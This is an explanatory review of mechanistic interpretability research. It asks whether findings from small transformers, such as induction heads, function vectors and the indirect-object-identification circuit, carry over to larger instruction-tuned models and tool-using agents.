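# Do findings from small language models hold in larger instruction-tuned models and tool-using agents?

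## Models, findings and what it means for a finding to transfer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, through experiments on their internal parts. Many of its best-known findings about language models come from small ones. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) studied several tiny transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) and found a component that copies repeated text. Once "Ada Lovelace" has appeared in a passage, this component makes "Lovelace" more likely to follow the next "Ada". The models had two layers or fewer and lacked half of the usual components. GPT-3, which the paper uses for comparison, has 96 layers.

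Findings from the two-layer model may or may not apply to how a present-day assistant chooses among forty tools listed in its prompt, such as web search, a calendar and a file editor. Using a tool looks like copying, because the assistant has to write out a name that is already in its prompt. But the two models differ in size, training and input, and any of these differences could affect whether the findings transfer.

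### Inside a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. It holds a few hundred numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one.

Each layer has a set of attention heads and a feed-forward layer, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The heads work in parallel and move information from earlier positions to later ones. Each head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, mixes information from those positions using these weights, and adds the result to the current hidden state. The MLP then transforms the hidden state at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), associates heads with routing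 information and MLPs with transforming it and retrieving facts.

Both parts add to what is already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing $h_\ell$ for the hidden states after layer $\ell$:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The last hidden state is therefore the sum of the numbers for the original token and the contributions of every head and every MLP along the way. The model uses that sum at the final position to compute a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The additive form makes this kind of research practical, since a researcher can remove or replace one term and run the rest of the network as before.

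### From predicting text to calling tools

A base model has learned only to predict the next token, so it may well continue a question with three more questions, as a web page would. Post-training is all the training after this stage, including instruction tuning, in which the model trains on requests paired with good responses, and reinforcement learning. The result is an instruction-tuned model. Developers format its conversations with a chat template, a fixed format in which special markers show where the system's instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies begin and end. The network still processes the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens.

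Tools enter by the same door. In Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide to a widely used software library, the developer supplies each tool as a function or a schema, and the chat template writes its description into the prompt. Here is the description of an invented tool, in the form in which Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, reads it:

```
{"type": "function",
 "function": {
   "name": "find_city",
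   "description": "Look up which city a landmark stands in.",
   "parameters": {
     "type": "object",
     "properties": {"landmark": {"type": "string"}},
     "required": ["landmark"]}}}
```

The part from "parameters" onward is the parameter schema, which lists the fields that a call may or must fill in. To use the tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the name `find_city` and the argument "Colosseum". A surrounding program then runs the function, appends the result to the conversation and lets the model continue. Qwen's *Function Calling*, the documentation for these models, describes the technique as "essentially implemented using prompt engineering". A model that repeats this loop over several turns is a tool-using agent. The fixed text around the user's request (role instructions, tool descriptions, format templates) is its prompt scaffold.

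### Five methods and the Colosseum

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider which parts of a network are responsible when a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

Activation patching tests a component's role by copying its output from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, replacing that MLP's output with the saved one. If the score of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", the MLP carries information about which landmark the sentence concerns. The two prompts share their language, grammar and topic, so patching a component that handles only those will have no effect. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour,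 while copying in the reverse direction tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ when two heads can each supply "Rome", because either is enough but disrupting one may change little.

Ablation gives less specific evidence. The researcher replaces the MLP's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and checks what the model can no longer do. If the model stops predicting "Rome", the MLP's output may have carried information about the landmark, or it may have carried the information that the text is in English or that a place name should come next.

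To build a probe, a researcher collects hidden states from many sentences about landmarks, labels each with the right country, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a form the classifier can use, but not whether the model uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes this gap between presence and use a central criticism of the field. It cites cases in which a probe reads a property accurately, but pushing the hidden state along the direction the probe identified does not reliably change the model's behaviour.

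Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden state to change its output. One such steering vector is the average hidden state over sentences about landmarks in Paris minus the average over sentences about landmarks in Rome. Adding it to the hidden state in the middle of the Colosseum sentence may change the answer to "Paris". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, lists as unclear how well steering vectors generalize beyond the prompts that produced them.

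A sparse autoencoder needs no labels in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

where $z$ lists how active each dictionary entry, or feature, is, $D(z)$ is the rebuilt hidden state, and $\lambda$ sets the price of using many features. One feature might be active on mentions of the Colosseum, the Vatican and the Tiber, and a researcher would label it "Rome". The label is a guess from examples, to be checked by steering with the feature or ablating it. The dictionary also belongs to one model. Feature 4,012 in one has no counterpart by number in another, a problem that *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models for program code, raises against using these features for comparisons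 between models.

Patching and ablation give the strongest evidence of the five, but that evidence is local. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patching result holds for the prompts tested and supports no claim about others. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, add another limit. Suppose patching a head shifts the gap between two answers by 0.5. Patching one component at a time generally cannot show whether the shift would still be 0.5 if some earlier head behaved differently, because it skips the states in which both have changed. They ran 185 tests on pairs of components in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. In 171 of them, the interaction they looked for showed up more than ten times as strongly (in mean square) when they patched both components together. Moving to another model changes every earlier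 component at once, so there is little reason to expect an effect to keep the same size, though it may be more likely to keep the same direction.

### Three differences at once

A typical small-model study and an agent differ first in the size and architecture of the model. Larger models have usually also seen more data, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, says that GPT-2 small may for such reasons rely on mechanisms qualitatively different from those of larger models. The components differ too. In Llama 3, several attention heads share some of their internal computations. In DeepSeek-V3, a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, so a finding about "the MLP in layer 10" has no exact equivalent in that model.

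The second difference is post-training, and the third is the form of the input. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* that earlier mechanistic work typically used prompts of 10 to 30 tokens. They tested their own results on agent conversations that ran from 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and offered 16 to 43 tools.

A study might look for a mechanism from GPT-2 small in an instruction-tuned model of 8 billion parameters that is reading forty tool descriptions, and not find it. The failure would not show whether the model's size, its training or the prompt was responsible. If each of these differences is coded as 0 or 1 and $y$ is the strength of the effect, the study has measured only $y(1,1,1) - y(0,0,0)$. This quantity is the sum of three separate effects, three interactions between pairs and one interaction among all three, and more careful measurement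 cannot separate these seven unknowns. A success is easier to interpret because the finding has at least held under the combined changes, though two of them may have cancelled out.

The remedy is to change one factor at a time, and some studies come close. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) kept to one model family and compared sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Many of the features corresponded, though the comparison covers only two model sizes. Gong and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the input. A steering vector they derived from short coding prompts stopped every tool call on prompts of that kind, but only a little over a third of the calls in long multi-tool conversations.

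*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tests post-training alone by comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions, scoring how far different languages share internal representations. In the smallest BLOOM model, with 560 million parameters, instruction tuning raised the peak score from 0.21 to 0.84. In the larger BLOOM models the gain was between 0.02 and 0.07, and in Qwen3 and SmolLM3 the change was negligible, apparently because those base models already scored high. The effect of instruction tuning therefore depends on the model being tuned. Because of this interaction, changing each factor once from the same starting point may not show what effect it has in other models.

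Some combinations of model and prompt are also impractical to test. Giving a small model an agent's prompt would isolate the effect of the prompt, but only if the model could do the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports falling back on a name-tracking exercise because GPT-2 small cannot follow agent-style instructions.

### The same in what respect?

Even a clean comparison needs a criterion for deciding whether a finding transfers. Elhage and colleagues' equations show that the attention heads in a layer add their outputs together, so changing the order of the heads doesn't change what the model does. The fact that head 7 in layer 5 copies text in one model is therefore no reason to look at head 7 in layer 5 of another.

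Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows a solution from neurophysiology, where no two brains match cell for cell and researchers still speak of the same cell type. Trott, a cognitive scientist, proposes five respects in which a mechanism might correspond across models. With the copying head as the example, each yields a different claim, which may be true or false independently of most of the others:

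- Function: both models contain heads that raise the score of whatever followed the current token last time.
- Position: in both, these heads sit about halfway up the stack. (A claim about absolute position would name the layer.)
- Time of development: in both, the heads appear after about two billion tokens of training.
- Relation to other components: in both, the copying head depends on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the preceding token.
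- Configuration: in both, the weights of these heads occupy the same region of weight space.

Trott treats function as the minimum requirement. The other four are not required, but agreement on them makes it more credible that two mechanisms are the same in more than name. Configuration is probably the hardest to test, because rotating the space of hidden states and adjusting all the weight matrices to match changes the weights but not the model's behavior. Comparing raw weights therefore means little, and a claim about configuration has to concern a quantity that rotation doesn't change.

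In practice, a finding can transfer in one respect but not another. Trott followed heads that attend to the preceding token through the training of small Pythia models and found that they appeared at consistent times but in much less consistent locations. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish weak universality, in which models converge on the same algorithms, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge. They find decent support for weak universality and fragile support for strong universality. *What, Where, and How* criticizes most of the literature for treating universality as a single yes-or-no question. In its data, the ranking of overlap between programming languages held from model to model, but the amount of overlap did not.

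From here on, "transfer" therefore means that a finding made on one model or kind of input also holds on another, in a respect stated beforehand. The last condition matters most, because a researcher who chooses among the five respects afterwards will nearly always find one that matches.

### Which models is a finding about?

Trott argues that interpretability researchers rarely say which population of language models they want to describe, or why the models they studied represent it. They study particular model instances, each with its own architecture, initial weights and training data, but write as though the results applied to language models in general. Similarly, a psychologist who tests two hundred students has to say whom the students represent. Psychology relies too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries, much as interpretability does on GPT-2 small.

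Better sampling has limited value because nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like. Existing models are the ones that companies and laboratories had reason to build. *MIB* uses four models chosen to cover a range of sizes, families and abilities, and acknowledges that any such set will be incomplete. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) specifies its sample exactly as 1,418 model instances, including models of three architectures trained from the same six random seeds on the same text. But the count includes snapshots of the same model at different points in training, so there are far fewer independent cases, and the models trained for the three-architecture comparison all have fewer than 170 million parameters. Prompts also need to be sampled. Trott leaves them out of the definition of an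 instance, noting only that they could be added, but for an agent the prompt may be the most important difference.

Even if automated tools could map the circuits of any new model in an afternoon, there would still be reasons to study how findings transfer between models. Trott argues that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the maps agree and differ. Mapping a model also requires its weights, and many production models, the ones that developers deploy to users, have unpublished weights. For those models, researchers outside the company can only draw inferences from other models and test outward behaviour.

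Trott suggests that a mechanism is a good first candidate for transfer if its function concerns the sequences of tokens that the model actually processes, and if it plainly helps predict the next token. A head for "honesty" meets neither condition very well, but the copying head, which is the candidate Trott names, meets both.

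## Induction heads and learning from examples in the prompt

Researchers call the copying head an induction head. Soon after discovering it, the same group at Anthropic proposed that induction heads might account for most of a language model's ability to learn from its prompt, in models of any size. Later studies found these heads in every model examined, but their importance depended on the model's size and on how researchers defined "learning from the prompt."

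### How two heads complete a repeated name

Take a passage in which "Ada Lovelace" occurs once and "Ada" has just occurred again. The token the model needs, "Lovelace", stands earlier in the text, but the hidden state there starts out with no information about what came before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that "Lovelace" and the second "Ada" therefore have nothing in common at first, so a single layer of attention cannot connect them. Two layers can:

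1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information forward. The hidden state at "Lovelace" now also records that "Ada" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "Ada", with what each earlier position records about its predecessor. "Lovelace" matches, so the head attends there.
3. The head copies the identity of "Lovelace" into the current hidden state, which raises that token's score as the next word.

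This procedure works for any repeated pair, including pairs of random tokens, so researchers can use random tokens to find such heads. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) show a model the same random sequence twice. They count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that came next the first time and its output makes that next token more likely.

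This definition describes what the head does but not how it does it. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 gets the same result in a different way, with an earlier head finding the previous copy of the current token and passing its position to a later head, which attends to the token after it. So even the standard example of a shared mechanism may have the same function in different models but be built from parts that connect differently.

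### The case made in 2022

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Some were small models of one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and others were full-scale models of 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage jumped within the first few billion tokens of training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. (An increase of one nat in log-probability multiplies the probability by about 2.7.) Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models formed no induction heads, and their advantage grew little.

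After the jump, a model was better at completing "The Dursleys" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where the name occurs several times. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two interventions tested whether induction heads cause the improvement. In the first, the researchers modified the attention heads. A head decides where to attend by comparing the current position with a "key" from each earlier one, and they mixed each key with its predecessor's:

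$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The mixing replaces the previous-token head, so one layer should be enough to form induction heads. After this change, one-layer models did show the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier. The second intervention was to ablate the induction heads, which removed nearly all in-context learning in small models without MLPs.

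Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational in large models, because they had no ablations for the large ones.

Olsson and colleagues extended their findings from small models to large ones mainly by analogy, since the same jump occurred at every size. They also gave examples from their 13-billion-parameter model. One head copied random sequences but also attended from words in a translation to the matching words in the original. Another worked on lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Such heads suggested that induction might also work on tokens that are similar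 rather than identical. However, Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that large models have many more heads, so other mechanisms built from several heads might form during the same part of training and matter more.

The narrowest part of the finding, that models contain induction heads, has held up well. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports them in all eight small open models it examined, with scores between 0.87 and 0.98, where a random head would score about 0.01. It also warns against attributing too much to these heads, because in Pythia-70M, removing the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

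### When previous-token heads form, and where

If induction depends on previous-token heads, those heads should also recur across models. Trott measured this by scoring each head $h$ on how much attention it pays to the preceding token:

$$R_h = \frac{A_h(2,1) + A_h(3,2) + \dots + A_h(n,n-1)}{n-1}$$

Here $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence. A head that attended only to the preceding token would score 1. Trott computed the score on ten English stories for Pythia models of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions, trained from different random seeds, and Trott tested each version at 16 points in training.

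In all four sizes, the highest-scoring head began to stand out at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve with the training step as its only input explained 95% of the variance across all 36 models. Some of that fit is expected, because any set of scores that starts low and ends high will follow some rising curve, but the fit would have been much worse if the models had developed induction heads at very different times. Size had a small effect, with larger models developing these heads slightly earlier and more steeply, and reaching higher scores.

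Location was much less regular. In the 14-million-parameter model, changing only the seed could move the strongest heads from layer 3 to layer 4. Location also agreed little across model sizes, apart from a slight tendency towards the middle layers. Trott measured only attention patterns, so the study doesn't show whether induction heads use the output of these heads.

### Function vectors

Olsson and colleagues measured whether text becomes easier for a model to predict as it goes on. Most people who write prompts care about a different ability, few-shot learning, which means doing a task based on a few examples in the prompt. For example, given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should answer "late". Literal copying cannot produce this answer because "late" is not in the prompt.

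Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. They first ran a model on many antonym prompts and averaged each head's output at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated anything, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. If the right answer became more likely, that head carried information about the task. They ranked heads by this effect across many tasks and added up the averages of the top group, $\mathcal{A}$:

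$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t}$$

Here $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $h$ on task $t$, and $v_t$ is the function vector for that task. The heads in $\mathcal{A}$ are function-vector heads.

Adding the vector to a hidden state about a third of the way up the model often makes the model do the task without any examples. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, a vector from ten heads raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, a vector from 100 heads raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. The tests included only questions that the model could answer when it had ten examples. The evidence for function vectors included causal tests on a large model from the start, unlike the evidence for induction heads.

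### Which heads does few-shot learning depend on?

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds of head directly in twelve base models: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and the largest, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are distinct but related, which was the main difficulty. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven of the twelve models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15%. Yet in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the top induction heads in an experiment will therefore also remove some function-vector heads, and researchers may attribute their effect to induction.

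To avoid this, they removed heads with high induction scores but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They replaced each removed head's output with its average, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt.

In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. The difference between them grew with model size. Above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it a lot. Yin and Steinhardt also used the measure from 2022, which is how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. But on that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew.

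The 2022 claim therefore needs two restrictions. Olsson and colleagues said they were measuring the predictability of later tokens, but many readers took the result to cover few-shot learning as well, where it mostly fails. The failure is also clearer in larger models. Ablations on Pythia-70M alone would have suggested that the two kinds of head matter about equally. Induction scores were similar across the twelve models, so larger models still have induction heads, but the heads' importance for few-shot learning does not carry over from smaller models.

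Induction may still matter during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared by about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which then fell, and no head made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether these heads implement both mechanisms, but find this harder to reconcile with the damage from removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores.

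*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) later found the same split in three more models. However, a model that gained layers during training and another that reused its layers both depended more on induction heads than a standard model did, so size is not the only thing that affects this balance. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models by how sensitive they were to the labels in the examples, and found that some of these heads pushed against the correct answer.

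Whether induction has lost its place in few-shot learning also depends on how literally one takes the term. The standard test uses random tokens, so it finds heads that match exact repeats. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters handle prompts of this kind:

```
The hotel lost our booking twice -> bar
We laughed all the way home -> foo
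My train broke down in the rain ->
```

The right answer is "bar", the label for bad experiences. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence (good or bad) into the hidden state at that sentence's label. About ninety heads in later layers then attend from the end of the prompt to the labels whose recorded class matches the class of the new sentence, and copy those labels. These are the same steps as in the Ada Lovelace example, with a class in place of a token. Gao and Gao describe the later heads as induction heads that match by class.

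The heads that score highest on the standard test can be quite different ones. When Gao and Gao removed sixteen of them from Llama-3.2-3B, the model's preference for the right label improved by about a nat. This fits Yin and Steinhardt's result that literal copying heads contribute little to few-shot accuracy. It also gives some support to the 2022 idea that induction can work on similar items, though Gao and Gao studied only short sentences with two possible labels.

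### Function vectors on 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether function vectors and two related methods work beyond the few models researchers had developed them on. The tests used up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

One of the methods, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual. It compares the model's next-word probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer, and favours words whose probability has risen. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models. On one measure from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two models improved, five stayed the same and three got worse. The original paper had reported results only for the first Llama family, which was one of the two that improved.

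DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer, which would make an early layer a useful contrast. Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low and then rose at the same layer. Comparing with an early layer therefore gives little information about which answer is right.

They tested function vectors and task vectors on many more models, using eleven tasks such as antonyms, capital cities and translation. A task vector is a whole hidden state taken from a prompt with examples. It replaces the hidden state in a prompt without examples, whereas a function vector is added to that state. For both methods, the table gives the share of model-task pairs in which the vector recovered more than half, or more than 90%, of the accuracy that the model reached with five examples. The fraction of models that failed cannot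 be worked out from these shares.

| Method | More than half | More than 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

Even after a search for the best settings, function vectors fell short of the halfway mark in about a quarter of the pairs.

The weak assumption here was that only a few heads are responsible for the task. On the capital-cities task in GPT-J, the model that Todd and colleagues studied most closely, two heads were nearly enough. In a Mistral model of similar size, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. The methods also assume that the vector will work at some layer, but Da Silva and colleagues found no such layer in some models.

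Size does not explain these failures. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more, and Todd and colleagues had already used function vectors successfully in a model with 70 billion parameters. Da Silva and colleagues compared the number of layers and heads, the vocabulary size and other design features, and found no pattern. A finding may hold in a small model and in one ten times larger, yet fail in another model of the same size, for reasons nobody has identified.

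The failures also don't contradict Yin and Steinhardt, whose ablations show that few-shot learning depends on function-vector heads. Steering is a stricter test, because one averaged vector, added at one layer, has to replace everything the examples contributed.

### Flipped labels

Suppose a prompt labels enthusiastic film reviews "negative" and hostile ones "positive", then asks for the label of a new review. The model can follow the examples or the ordinary meaning of the words. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google used such prompts to compare small and large models from several families. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score lower.

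In many families, large models lost accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose, but small models did not. The pattern was clearest in InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned family from OpenAI, and weaker in Codex and PaLM. The usual interpretation was that only large models can override what they had already learned about a label's meaning.

The original data already contained exceptions. Base GPT-3 models mostly did not show the pattern, probably because even the largest scored close to chance on many tasks, so its accuracy could not fall much further. On a dataset called SUBJ, models of every size lost accuracy, and Wei and colleagues could not explain why.

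When the examples in a prompt have reversed labels, a model's accuracy can fall because it is confused or because it has adopted those labels. On a task with two labels, confusion pushes accuracy towards 50%, while adopting the reversed labels pushes it well below 50%. The distinction matters because larger models also tend to be more sensitive to noise in the prompt. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proposes a theoretical explanation for this sensitivity.

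Later results on open models are mixed. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models were usually significantly worse at learning flipped labels than ordinary ones. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that models of this size cannot reverse their labels. The paper's main measure cannot support that conclusion, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible. The accuracies are more informative. With eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped label for about 52% of film reviews, which is close to chance. The examples disturbed the model's usual answers but did not teach it the reversed rule.

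By contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks where the answer depends on the given text. This rules out a simple size threshold that holds for every model and task. It doesn't isolate the effect of size, though, because those two models' architectures also differ from a standard transformer's.

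Gao and Gao made the most controlled comparison, running the same twelve-example prompts on four sizes of Qwen3. They measured how strongly each base model preferred the label that the examples called for, once with ordinary labels and once with the same labels swapped. Half the sum of the two results gives the effect of the examples, and half the difference gives the effect of the label words' meaning. With swapped labels the two effects oppose each other, so the model's net preference for following the examples is the first effect minus the second.

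| Qwen3 base model | Pull of the examples (nats) | Pull of word meaning (nats) | Net preference with flipped labels (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

The 2023 trend appears here as a gradual shift. The pull of word meaning and the pull of the examples both grow with model size, but the pull of the examples grows faster. The smallest model is evenly balanced, while the largest favours the flipped label by a factor of nearly three. The combined effect of the class-matching heads also grows with size. Other heads weaken the pull of word meaning, and their combined effect rises from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest.

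Gao and Gao then tested the instruction-tuned version of the 4B model. The pull of word meaning and the pull of the examples were both about two and a half times as strong as in the base model, at 6.75 and 7.30 nats, so the balance between them hardly changed. They had expected tuning to strengthen only the pull of word meaning. When they kept only the 189 heads they had identified in the base model, 79% of the pull of the examples remained.

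## The circuit for tracking names in a sentence

An induction head is one component with one job. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain a whole task, by tracing how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like this one:

```
When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to
```

The next word should be "Mary". The recipient is the indirect object of the sentence, so the task is called indirect object identification. A model can solve it simply by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

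Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John})$$

Over 100,000 sentences with varying names, places and objects, the average was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences. The measure ignores every other word in the vocabulary, so it isolates the choice between the two names from the question of whether a name should come next at all. (The average probability of the right name was only 49%.)

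### Seven kinds of head

The researchers worked backwards from the output, using a refinement of activation patching called path patching. It replaces what one head sends to one chosen later component and leaves the head's other connections alone. The replacements came from sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but lack the repetition. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. In the order in which information moves through it:

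- **Duplicate-token heads** act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record where the name occurred before.
- **Previous-token heads** and **induction heads** supply the same information by a longer route. They work as in the Ada Lovelace example and match the second "John" to "went", the word after the first. Here, though, the output serves as a pointer to the first "John" and not as a prediction of "went".
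- **S-inhibition heads** (S for subject) act at the final "to". They attend to the second "John" and change what the name-mover heads look for, so that those heads attend less to "John". The position of the first "John" matters more for this than the name itself.
- **Name-mover heads** also act at "to". They place 59% of their attention on "Mary", on average, and copy it to the output.
- **Negative name-mover heads** lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being overconfident.
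- **Backup name-mover heads** take over if the name movers fail. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads now did the copying.

The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when every head outside it was set to its average output, but it failed a harder test of completeness. If the circuit were complete, removing some of its heads would reduce the logit difference by the same amount in the circuit alone as in the full model. For some sets of heads, the two results differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference, so the circuit omits other components that the model can use for the task. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads with a strong direct effect on the output, but some of these did not attend to the two names.

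### When "Mary" occurs twice

The rule about repeated names should break down if both names repeat, as they do when the words "Mary was happy" follow "store" in the example above. Dropping every repeated name leaves nothing to output. Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 23% of such sentences, so it got worse but still mostly succeeded. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the isolated circuit on them, and then searched for a new circuit with the same method. These are the logit differences:

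| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit performed better than the model it was meant to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit, which is to cut every path outside it. Those paths included the ones that would have carried information about the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads. Only information about the repeated "John" reached them, so the circuit was very unlikely to make a mistake.

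The circuits for the new prompts contained the same 26 heads as the original circuit, with 10 or 20 connections added to the original 110. The three-step rule, however, turned out to be too simple. These results come from one model and a few sentence templates.

### The same algorithm in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the circuits for four tasks through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest model never learned the name task, so they checked the name circuit only in models with at least 160 million parameters.

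Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model's performance stayed level because other heads compensated. Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm stayed the same despite such changes by measuring how much of the influence on each step came from the expected type of head. For example, they compared the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers with that of all earlier heads. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they stayed stable through training at every model size tested.

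But the 160M circuit had no duplicate-token heads, while the larger ones did. The heads that lower the score of a repeated name hurt performance in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia, where they mostly acted on the wrong name. Larger models also had larger circuits. In Trott's terms, function transferred, and so did time of development, since name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in all the models. The identity of the heads did not transfer, even between stages of training. *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas) studied a related task, working out who did what to whom, and found that 24 to 51% of circuit components carried over between model sizes.

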